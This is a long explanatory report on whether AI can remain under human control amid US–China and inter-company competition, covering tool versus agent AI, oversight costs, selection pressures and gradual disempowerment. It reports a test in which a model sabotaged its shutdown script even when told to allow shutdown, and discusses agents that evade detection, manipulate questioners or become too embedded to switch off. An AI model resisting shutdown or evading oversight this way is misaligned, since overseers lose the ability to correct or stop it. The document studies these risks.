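# Whether AI can remain a tool under human control amid international competition

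## What human control of AI means and who is competing

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practical ability of people to understand, direct, override and shut down an AI system. Many governments and AI companies say they want to keep this control. They are also competing to build stronger systems and use them sooner than their rivals. Journalists and politicians usually call this contest the AI race. The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that the United States and China are still racing while both voice concern about the risks. People disagree about whether human control is compatible with this competition, partly because they dispute facts, such as how close the competitors are, and partly because they use "control" to mean several different things.

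### Tools and agents

An AI system that only gives advice seems easier to control than one that acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based a proposal on this idea. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Karnofsky explained the proposal more fully in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of AI more intelligent than people.

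*Tools versus agents* quotes the critique's distinction between tool AI and agent AI. Both calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D. A tool AI then tells its user what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also score well, while an agent AI executes A. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than its users can but leaves the driving to them.

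*Tools versus agents* also gives an extreme case in which the last step would matter. Someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would list both and leave a person to reject the first.

The safeguard works only if the person understands the plan. A plan that openly calls for mass murder is easy to reject, but one with a thousand steps, some in molecular biology, is much harder to vet. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that a system confined to answering questions might still manipulate the people who ask them. Karnofsky had insisted that a tool differs from an "oracle", an AI with its own goals that people keep in a box and question. The Singularity Institute's side disagreed, and *Reply to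 Holden on 'Tool AI'* classes the proposal as a planning oracle that does not modify itself. Requiring human approval is also a commercial difficulty, because people want a self-driving car that does not wait for their approval at every turn.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed studying how people produce AI systems and what services those systems provide. Earlier studies had mostly pictured very advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. According to the reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)*, in such a service a system performs a particular task and delivers a result of fixed scope with limited time and resources, whereas an agent pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited period. On Drexler's account, agents are one product that people may choose to build, and progress does not depend on them. *Reframing Superintelligence*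 still allows for bounded services to automate human tasks gradually but, in the end, thoroughly.

By Karnofsky's test, the leading systems of late 2026 can work as agents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out the original flaws. It then built working attacks on six recent versions without human input, for about $1,000 each. By Drexler's test, GLM 5.3 was providing a service, because it had one task and ran in an offline environment that the researchers controlled. Such agents also still need human judgement in most professional work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answer "not yet" to the question of whether AI could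 take over the jobs.

In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. A tool is an AI system that acts within limits set by people, who can direct, correct and stop it. One system can be both, as GLM 5.3 was in the Firefox test, because "agent" describes how a system works and "tool" describes its relation to people. Much of the argument about competition is over whether agents will remain tools once limits and supervision become expensive.

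### Three kinds of control

An operator controls an AI system when the person or team running it can direct, correct and stop it. A state controls AI when the companies and armed forces that use it obey the government's laws and orders about what they may build and where they may deploy it. Humanity's control of AI's overall course is harder to define. It exists to the extent that people together could still choose a different speed or direction for AI, and could reverse a choice that turned out badly.

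Suppose that two companies in rival countries each use AI agents to design their next models, and each has a working stop button. Managers at both companies believe the work is moving too fast for anyone to check, but neither company presses the button because the other would then take the lead. All the AI systems obey their operators, yet nobody chose the pace of the work and neither company can change it alone.

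A state can lose control of an AI model even while the model's users keep control of it. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it. After that, neither the company nor its government can withdraw the model, although each user can still switch off their own copy. Conversely, a government may have full authority over an army whose officers do not understand the software they operate. Writers who warn of "loss of control" mean that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that matter to them, and it helps to ask which people each writer has in mind.

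### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners classify human control by a person's role in a system's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop approves each action in advance. A person on the loop supervises while the system acts, and can intervene. A person out of the loop neither approves actions nor supervises them. The terms are most familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, but they apply equally to office software. A coding agent may need a programmer's approval for every command, run while the programmer watches, or work unsupervised overnight.

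A person with the formal right to intervene in an AI system also needs time, information, skill and authority to control it, and a lack of any one of these can defeat that control. For example, a supervisor might watch an agent that defends a company's computer network. If the agent acts many times a second, a bad action does its damage before the supervisor can react. If the supervisor sees only the agent's own summary, that summary may omit something important. A supervisor who never learned to defend a network by hand may see that something is wrong but not know what to do instead. A supervisor who needs a vice-president's permission to shut the network down on a working day, and whose career would be ruined by a false alarm, will usually leave it running.

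A person in the loop therefore does not necessarily have more control than a person on the loop. An employee who approves 500 requests a day, spending five seconds on each, is in the loop but controls very little. A colleague who is on the loop of a slow process, with a clear display and the power to halt it, may have much more control.

Good supervision also takes time, and the delay can be dangerous. The attacks in the Firefox test exploit what Bogaart and colleagues call the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. A software company that spends longer checking a fix after its code is public gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

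### The competitors and the distance between them

The United States and China are the main competitors among states. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Other countries, including France, where Mistral is based, build models on a smaller scale. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China.

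They compete for military, economic and research advantages. Military and intelligence services want better planning, surveillance and cyberattack, and the Firefox test gives some idea of what a freely available model already offers them. The economic stakes became visible in early 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology stocks to lose about $1 trillion in value. In research, a lead may widen over time because companies use AI to develop the next AI.

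Companies also race against others in their own country, and that race is close. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October. The eight-point spread among these three American companies equals the average gap Epoch AI found between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones (those with published weights) in early 2026. An American company that slows down therefore has to worry about rivals at home as well as in China.

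At the end of 2026, the leading Chinese models were about three months behind the leading American ones, by the most recent measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The method compares open models with closed ones, so a stronger closed model from China would narrow the national gap. Unreleased American models could widen it, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. China leads in open-weight models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

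Estimates of the gap vary. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four. The gap remains wider in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

Some reports put the gap close to zero. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a similar figure of around 3%. But a small difference in score can take months to make up. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 8% below Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and three months behind it. The gap in months is more useful for judging a race, because the percentage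 depends on where the scale starts.

The American lead in months does not determine how long the United States could pause without losing it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which is training one model on the output of another. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output for distillation. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy, so the gap might close more slowly than the figure of three months suggests. How much more slowly depends on the size of the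 homegrown part.

### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up in a race that neither wants. The standard explanation in international relations is the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. One state arms for its own safety. Its neighbour, unsure of the motive, feels less safe and arms too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to begin. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, since a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The contest over chips has followed a similar course. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne describes the training of Chinese models on the output of American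 models as partly a way to offset those restrictions, and that training gives Washington a reason to restrict more.

### The argument that competition erodes control

The case for thinking that AI will not stay a tool has three steps.

1. Competition rewards speed. Whoever develops or deploys AI sooner gains customers, military strength or a lead in research.
2. Control costs speed. Testing a system, approving its actions and stopping it for repairs all take time.
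3. Competitors therefore shed control, because any that keep it fall behind those that do not.

Those who expect competition to end human control of AI accept all three steps. Those who think ordinary institutions and self-interest will keep AI a tool dispute step 2. They argue that an AI system nobody can direct is a bad product and a bad weapon, so buyers, insurers and commanders will pay for control and developers will gain by supplying it.

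People who want their own side to win the race agree that speed matters and that control means giving up some of it. They dispute step 3, at least for the leader, because they think a country or company far enough ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, while one that is level with its rivals cannot. A lead of three months leaves less time for this than a lead of two years would.

The remaining view is that rivals should jointly stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all important fields. Its supporters dispute step 1 for such systems. They argue that there is no advantage in being first to build something nobody can control, and that governments that see this have a reason to make a deal. They therefore consider contacts such as the 2026 talks between Presidents Trump and Xi important.

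## The view that competition will take control out of human hands

People who expect competition to end human control of AI argue that sensible managers and officials will hand one decision after another to AI, because a rival would overtake them if they refused. They do not need to assume that an AI system will rebel or that any leader is reckless. Hendrycks (2023) predicts in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

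In autumn 2026, Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argued in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that fear of losing an advantage is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. They cited that year's break-ins by AI agents and a United Nations scientific panel's warning that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion piece published in Time on December 1, that key decisions across global society could soon pass from people to machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists races among the conditions that make every other AI risk worse, because developers in a race release systems before testing them adequately.

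These writers differ on how likely the outcome is. Torreggiani and colleagues would accept rapid adoption if safeguards kept pace. At the other extreme, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. On top of other dangers from AI, Critch saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to it in a way that ends in extinction.

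### Why a system that acts beats one that advises

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that customers want results more than advice, as with self-driving cars. It also argues that waiting for human approval slows a system down. The essay applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which holds that as the other steps in a process get faster, the slowest step increasingly determines the speed of the whole.

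Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another ten to check it. Dropping the check makes the process twice as fast. If a later model prepares the decision in one minute and the person still takes ten to check it, dropping the check makes the process eleven times as fast.

Human review of a machine's choices may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Overseers who nearly always accept a machine's choice also lose the skill to correct it.

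Gwern's technical reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results, which took it into positions that no human game had contained. Similarly, a recording of random robot arm movements would include almost no successful grips, so a system that only studied the recording could hardly learn to grip. A system that moved the arm could try something, see what happened and improve. Gwern also gives a short proof. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can match any adviser, and it will do better wherever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when to hold back.

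Developers have largely behaved as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them and they make business sense. But today's language models still get much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, without taking any actions. A company could therefore put a powerful predictor inside many narrow services, as Drexler proposed, and give each service little freedom.

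A larger gap in the argument is that it compares only what systems can do. A capable agent is still a tool if it stops when its operator tells it to. Gwern also concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there". The essay gives a good reason to expect agents to replace advisers, but whether people also stop supervising those agents depends on what they would lose by supervising them.

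### Speed and the price of approval

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind companies that do not. They cite a 2023 paper in which Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe how this pressure could spread as companies automate their work to act faster, and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar change in public institutions. Once officials compare human deliberation with the speed of an algorithm, they see deliberation as a bottleneck, and institutions "rationally optimize it away".

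An example with invented numbers shows how human approval of AI decisions can disappear even though nobody wants it to. Two freight companies, Alder and Birch, each have half of a market. Their AI agents quote prices, choose routes and hire carriers. At first a person approves every decision, which adds 50 minutes. A company that becomes an average of ten minutes faster than its rival takes five percentage points of the market from it, and each point is worth $1 million a year in profit.

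Both companies sort their decisions into five equal groups, from least to most risky. Having reviewers approve the decisions in the safest group saves $1 million a year by preventing errors, after deducting the reviewers' pay. Approval saves $2 million, $3 million and $4 million a year for the next three groups, and $8 million for the riskiest.

In the first year, Alder stops approving the safest group. Its average delay falls from 50 minutes to 40, which wins it $5 million in business from Birch, but it loses $1 million to errors. Birch then makes the same cut, because this wins back the $5 million at a cost of $1 million. Each company again has half the market but is $1 million a year worse off than at the start.

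The companies drop approval for the next three groups for the same reason. Even the fourth cut brings in $5 million and causes $4 million in errors. They then stop, because dropping approval for the riskiest group would bring in $5 million but cost $8 million. In the fifth year, however, their customers begin to buy through AI agents that take the first acceptable offer. A ten-minute lead is now worth nine points, so the companies drop the last approvals too.

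| Year | Decisions that a person approves | Average delay | Market shares when one company has cut | Market shares when both have cut | Yearly cost of added errors to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 50 minutes | – | 50 / 50 | $0 |
| 1 | 80% | 40 minutes | 55 / 45 | 50 / 50 | $1 million |
| 2 | 60% | 30 minutes | 55 / 45 | 50 / 50 | $3 million |
| 3 | 40% | 20 minutes | 55 / 45 | 50 / 50 | $6 million |
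| 4 | 20% | 10 minutes | 55 / 45 | 50 / 50 | $10 million |
| 5 | 0% | 0 minutes | 59 / 41 | 50 / 50 | $18 million |

Both companies would now be $18 million a year better off if they had kept full approval, but neither can go back alone without losing money. If Birch did, it would save $18 million, but it would be 50 minutes slower than Alder and would lose 45 of its 50 points, worth $45 million.

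Approval of the riskiest decisions survived for four years because the errors cost Birch and Alder more than the delay did. If outsiders had borne half of the $8 million in harm, each company would have dropped approval sooner, because it would have gained $5 million and lost only $4 million.

A law could also have changed the result. If both companies had to keep approval for the two riskiest groups, each would lose $6 million a year to errors instead of $18 million, and neither would lose customers to the other. Stock exchanges already have rules of this kind. Since the crash of 1987, American regulators have required trading to halt when prices fall too far. The halt applies to every trader, so none falls behind the others by waiting.

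The law works less well if Alder and Birch are in different countries. Suppose only Birch's government requires approval for the two riskiest groups, while Alder operates without approvals. Birch is then 20 minutes slower and loses $18 million in business, but the approvals save it only $12 million. This gives Birch a reason to ask its government to repeal the law, and the government a reason to consider the request.

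The example also assumes that customers care about delays of a few minutes. In financial trading and network defence, they may care about delays of far less than a second, but few patients choose a surgeon by how quickly the hospital replies. Where delay matters little, competitors have no reason to drop human approval for the sake of speed, although they may still want to save the reviewers' pay.

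### Selection among AI systems

In the freight example the AI systems stay the same and only the companies' rules change. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will change the systems as well, through natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes or living things:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
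2. Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, develop new versions by building on old ones or imitating competitors' systems, and keep the versions that sell. The process could also be very fast, because an AI generation may last days or even minutes, while a human generation lasts decades.

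Hendrycks expects selection to favour traits that weaken human control. Suppose one company instructs its agents never to break the law, and another instructs its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so in some situations they will earn more. Or suppose one AI system is easy to switch off, and another is so involved in daily operations that switching it off would stop the business. Managers will switch off the first more often, and the second will still be running years later, even if it has no wish to survive. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends.

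Hendrycks also thinks the trend has begun. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learn for themselves and perform much better, but their designers understand them less well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later survey that draws on Hendrycks's argument, extrapolates to an ecosystem of competing AIs that people may find hard to control in the long run.

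In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that people are breeding AI systems, much as they bred dogs. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but call those conditions a minimum. In the wild, variations are mostly small and blind, and traits pass mainly from parent to offspring. AI engineers can foresee the effects of many changes, redesign whole systems at once, borrow freely from competitors and select for obedience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same objection more strongly, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness, so its likely fault is flattering its users, the opposite of a drive to dominate them.

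Boudry still takes the Darwinian danger seriously. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies, but they disagree with him about whether a competitive market already amounts to such reproduction.

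Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have since challenged the comparison with breeding in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Boudry reports and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. The three scientists argue that nobody controls the breeding of AI centrally, because anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights. They also argue that developers breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape, whereas farmers bred cattle for milk, which does not help a cow escape. Boudry answers that dog breeding had no central control either, since thousands of separate breeders produced the many kinds of dog, and that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control.

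The comparison with chess is weak because a chess program cannot affect its own supervision, whereas an agent that writes software, spends money and reports on its own work can do so in several ways. A system that tends to flatter could also weaken human control without having any drive to dominate. Hendrycks notes that a system can spread merely by appearing useful, and a supervisor who hears mostly good news will find fewer reasons to intervene. Still, Boudry and Friederich have shown that Lewontin's conditions alone are not enough to predict which traits will spread, because that depends on who does the selecting and what they reward.

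Selection is strongest when many rivals compete and nobody can set rules for all of them. Gul counts three leading American laboratories and a few dozen Chinese ones at the frontier of AI, and a government can inspect that many companies. States regularly forbid profitable practices, such as selling untested medicines. Hendrycks agrees that rules can work, citing American commercial aviation, where deaths fell by 95% over 20 years under strict regulation. But aviation regulators learned from crashes, and Hendrycks wants rules for AI before the first disaster.

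No government stands above the United States and China. Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders expect a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy, and certain defeat if they do not. If autonomy guaranteed victory, the gamble would make sense to any government that considered loss of control less than ten times as bad as defeat. But the enemy can reason the same way. If both sides take the gamble and the risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them loses control, and neither is guaranteed victory. Hendrycks concludes that countries and companies need "unprecedented" cooperation to remove the competitive pressure, and cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rivals can agree to limit a danger.

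### States and firms that no longer need people

Selection would matter less if people could always vote or bargain for better rules. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could take away this power too, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. They call this gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they cannot work without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Companies need workers, who can strike, and customers, who have money to spend mainly because they have jobs. If AI systems do the work, supply the tax revenue and staff the security services, governments and companies can ignore people's wishes.

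On this view, competition drives each stage of the loss of human control. A state that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind one that gives these tasks to AI, and a company that relies on human managers may fall behind one that uses AI instead. Even before jobs are automated, young people stop training for those they expect to disappear, and employers stop paying for the training. Life might remain comfortable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, and a worse one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

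Their main evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and therefore depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same parallel with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It says that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The governments of those two countries spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, which fits the milder outcome better.

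Norway is a counterexample because it became rich from oil and remained democratic. Its parliament, courts and free press were well established before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. This history fits the recommendation in *Position* that governments pass a tax on AI early, while they still need their citizens' support. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, ministries and army. No state has yet been able to do without its people in all these roles, so rentier states provide only limited evidence of what would happen if one could.

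Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that feedback in such scenarios always reinforces the danger, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people who feel threatened organise, strike, vote and sometimes riot, and the expectation of advanced AI may provoke these reactions long before it arrives. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

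Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, so political resistance weakens as the economic pressure grows. Remedies can also create new dependence, since a state that supports people who have lost their jobs to AI gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. These are reasons why opposition might fail, not proof that it will. International competition is a further problem for Jedlička's objection, because protesters who slow automation in one country do not slow it in a rival country.

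### Whether people could take decisions back

At the end of 2026, people could still reverse most delegation to AI. None of the six models Epoch AI tested could take over the jobs of its staff, so employers still had people who knew the work and could resume it. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people could still intervene. They suggested laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation.

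They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule makes companies give up, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

Delegation becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. In the freight example, Alder could restore approval within a week if its reviewers still worked there. After ten years it would have to train new ones, perhaps with no experienced staff to teach them. If its rivals, customers and suppliers had all automated by then, Alder might be unable to deal with them at human speed. Hendrycks adds that AI systems may come to run power grids and financial systems, so that switching off the AI would itself be a disaster.

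Torreggiani and colleagues compare AI with the steam engine. Industrialists argued that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, and boilers kept exploding frequently into the early 1900s. Governments did eventually regulate boilers, which gives some reason for hope. But the workers killed belonged to a class that factories, armies and, increasingly, politicians depended on. Gradual disempowerment would leave people harmed by AI with much less power to demand the same protection.

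## The view that winning the race is what keeps AI under control

Many officials and AI executives agree that rivals will overtake anyone who slows down alone. They conclude that the safest position is far enough ahead to have time for safety work. They also argue that a hostile state with superior AI would take control away from everyone else, however well it controlled its own systems.

### The case for winning

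The US government has made winning the AI race an official aim. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House describes a "race to achieve global dominance" and wants to turn the American lead into "an enduring global alliance". In the plan's opening lines, quoted by Asia Times, the administration predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards.

President Trump defended American leadership at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. He called AI "almost completely good", said that its "bad elements" needed careful management, and promised to oppose attempts to "control and stifle" it. News reports differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, and IANS's *Trump opposes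 AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) have "robust", while the Associated Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) has "globalist". The difference matters because a president who opposed only globalist regulation could still accept strict American rules.

Trump does not argue in any of these reports that a lead makes AI safer. The best-known version of that argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on controlling AI more intelligent than people. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called controlling such AI an unsolved but solvable problem. He thought the most dangerous time would be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. A country with a "healthy lead" could then use up part of it to do extra work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals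 people intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and reject its conclusion. They add that Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* quotes a passage in which Aschenbrenner called a treaty between equals "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that being a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would therefore be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do the same.

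Some analysts think China would cheat on an AI arms control treaty from the start. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it. They compare this to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. Inspectors, they argue, could not catch the cheating because the same model can draft both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. They recommend denying China the means to build advanced AI and "going as quickly as possible".

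Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of the argument about hostile states. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that AI would free autocracies from depending on people who may refuse orders. If one country's armed forces owned a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and others had nothing similar, the others would be as helpless as mice at war with humans, and a global dictatorship could follow. People outside the winning country would then have lost control of AI, even if that country's rulers could switch off every machine.

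In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, an "entente", should use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He compared the offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Dodge and Hochberg cite the programme as a warning, because some of its technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Supporters of winning the race can therefore differ on how much the winner should share.

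### How its supporters have changed

Amodei's position has changed the most. In 2017, according to Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 the magazine counted him among the firmest supporters of winning such a race. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is more guarded. He still ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but ranks democracies second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own citizens. He therefore wants to arm democracies with AI "carefully and within limits". He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thinks restraint on biological weapons may be possible, since dictators do not want bioterrorism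 either.

The administration has changed its tone more than its aim. In February 2025, as Dodge and Hochberg recall, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen at least acknowledged a danger. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he then founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

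### China's case for self-reliance

Chinese leaders have a similar worry about the United States. Washington can stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips, and American companies can refuse them access to the best models. If China relied on either, foreigners could switch off its AI. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China should build AI hardware and software under its own control. Dawn (2025) describes Beijing's adoption of DeepSeek's cheaper models as part of a push for "algorithmic sovereignty", and Cairo Review reports that Huawei is trying to rebuild the entire chip supply chain within China.

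To become self-reliant, China has to catch up, but it doesn't have to win. American models could remain a few months better as long as nobody can cut off China's supply. Self-reliance is also compatible with shared rules, which Xi says China wants. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that, on the day of Trump's speech, Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

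Dodge and Hochberg see such appeals as a tactic. China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if others slowed down while it sped up. The tactic would work only if China could break the rules unnoticed, so their case depends heavily on the claim that inspection is impossible.

An American observer cannot easily tell whether China wants independence or wants to win the race, because either goal would lead it to build chip factories and train ever larger models.

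### Whether the lead is long enough to spend

A lead protects people only if it lasts long enough to finish the safety work it is meant to make time for. The American lead is about three months, and racing harder could shorten it.

If the leading country is six steps ahead of its rival and each takes one step a month, the leader can stop for six months before the rival catches up. If both double their speed, the leader is still six steps ahead, but the rival covers that distance in three months, which halves the time available for safety work. If only the leader doubles its speed, after a year it will be 18 steps ahead and can stop for 18 months.

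Racing therefore lengthens the lead only if the leader speeds up by more than its rival does. This is one reason people who want to win usually also want to keep chips from China. They can also reply that AI will speed up safety research. If alignment work went twice as fast, three months would accomplish as much as six months used to. This reply is reasonable as long as people can still check the results at that speed.

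The leader also has to know how long its lead is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are often wrong. Theft makes the lead even harder to judge. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that American laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were practically handing their secrets to Beijing. If spies have copied its best model, a government may believe it is six months ahead when it has no lead at all.

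American companies also race one another, so Anthropic could not use America's three-month lead to work on safety if OpenAI or Google would overtake it within one month. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, which would have removed this problem. But the Action Plan calls for innovation led by the private sector, and if the government leaves development to competing companies, it needs another way to make them all pause at once.

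### Whether the leader would spend it on safety

There is some evidence that leaders do pay for safety. Amodei reports that Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and that for some models these filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model. The Action Plan also includes investment in AI control and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This investment is the tenth of 15 items in the plan's first part, and the first item is removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

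But paying for research is much easier than giving up a lead. The pressure to continue would be greatest just when Aschenbrenner wants the leader to pause, because the next improvement would bring more power than any before it. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

Dodge and Hochberg recognise the danger and still recommend speed. They describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in seven. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that such systems are developing "a mind of their own", and that this makes it more important to stop the technology from spreading. Their policy might keep China from obtaining dangerous AI, but they do not say when the United States should slow down,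 and they offer no plan for controlling the AI that Americans build.

### Whether the first to arrive wins for good

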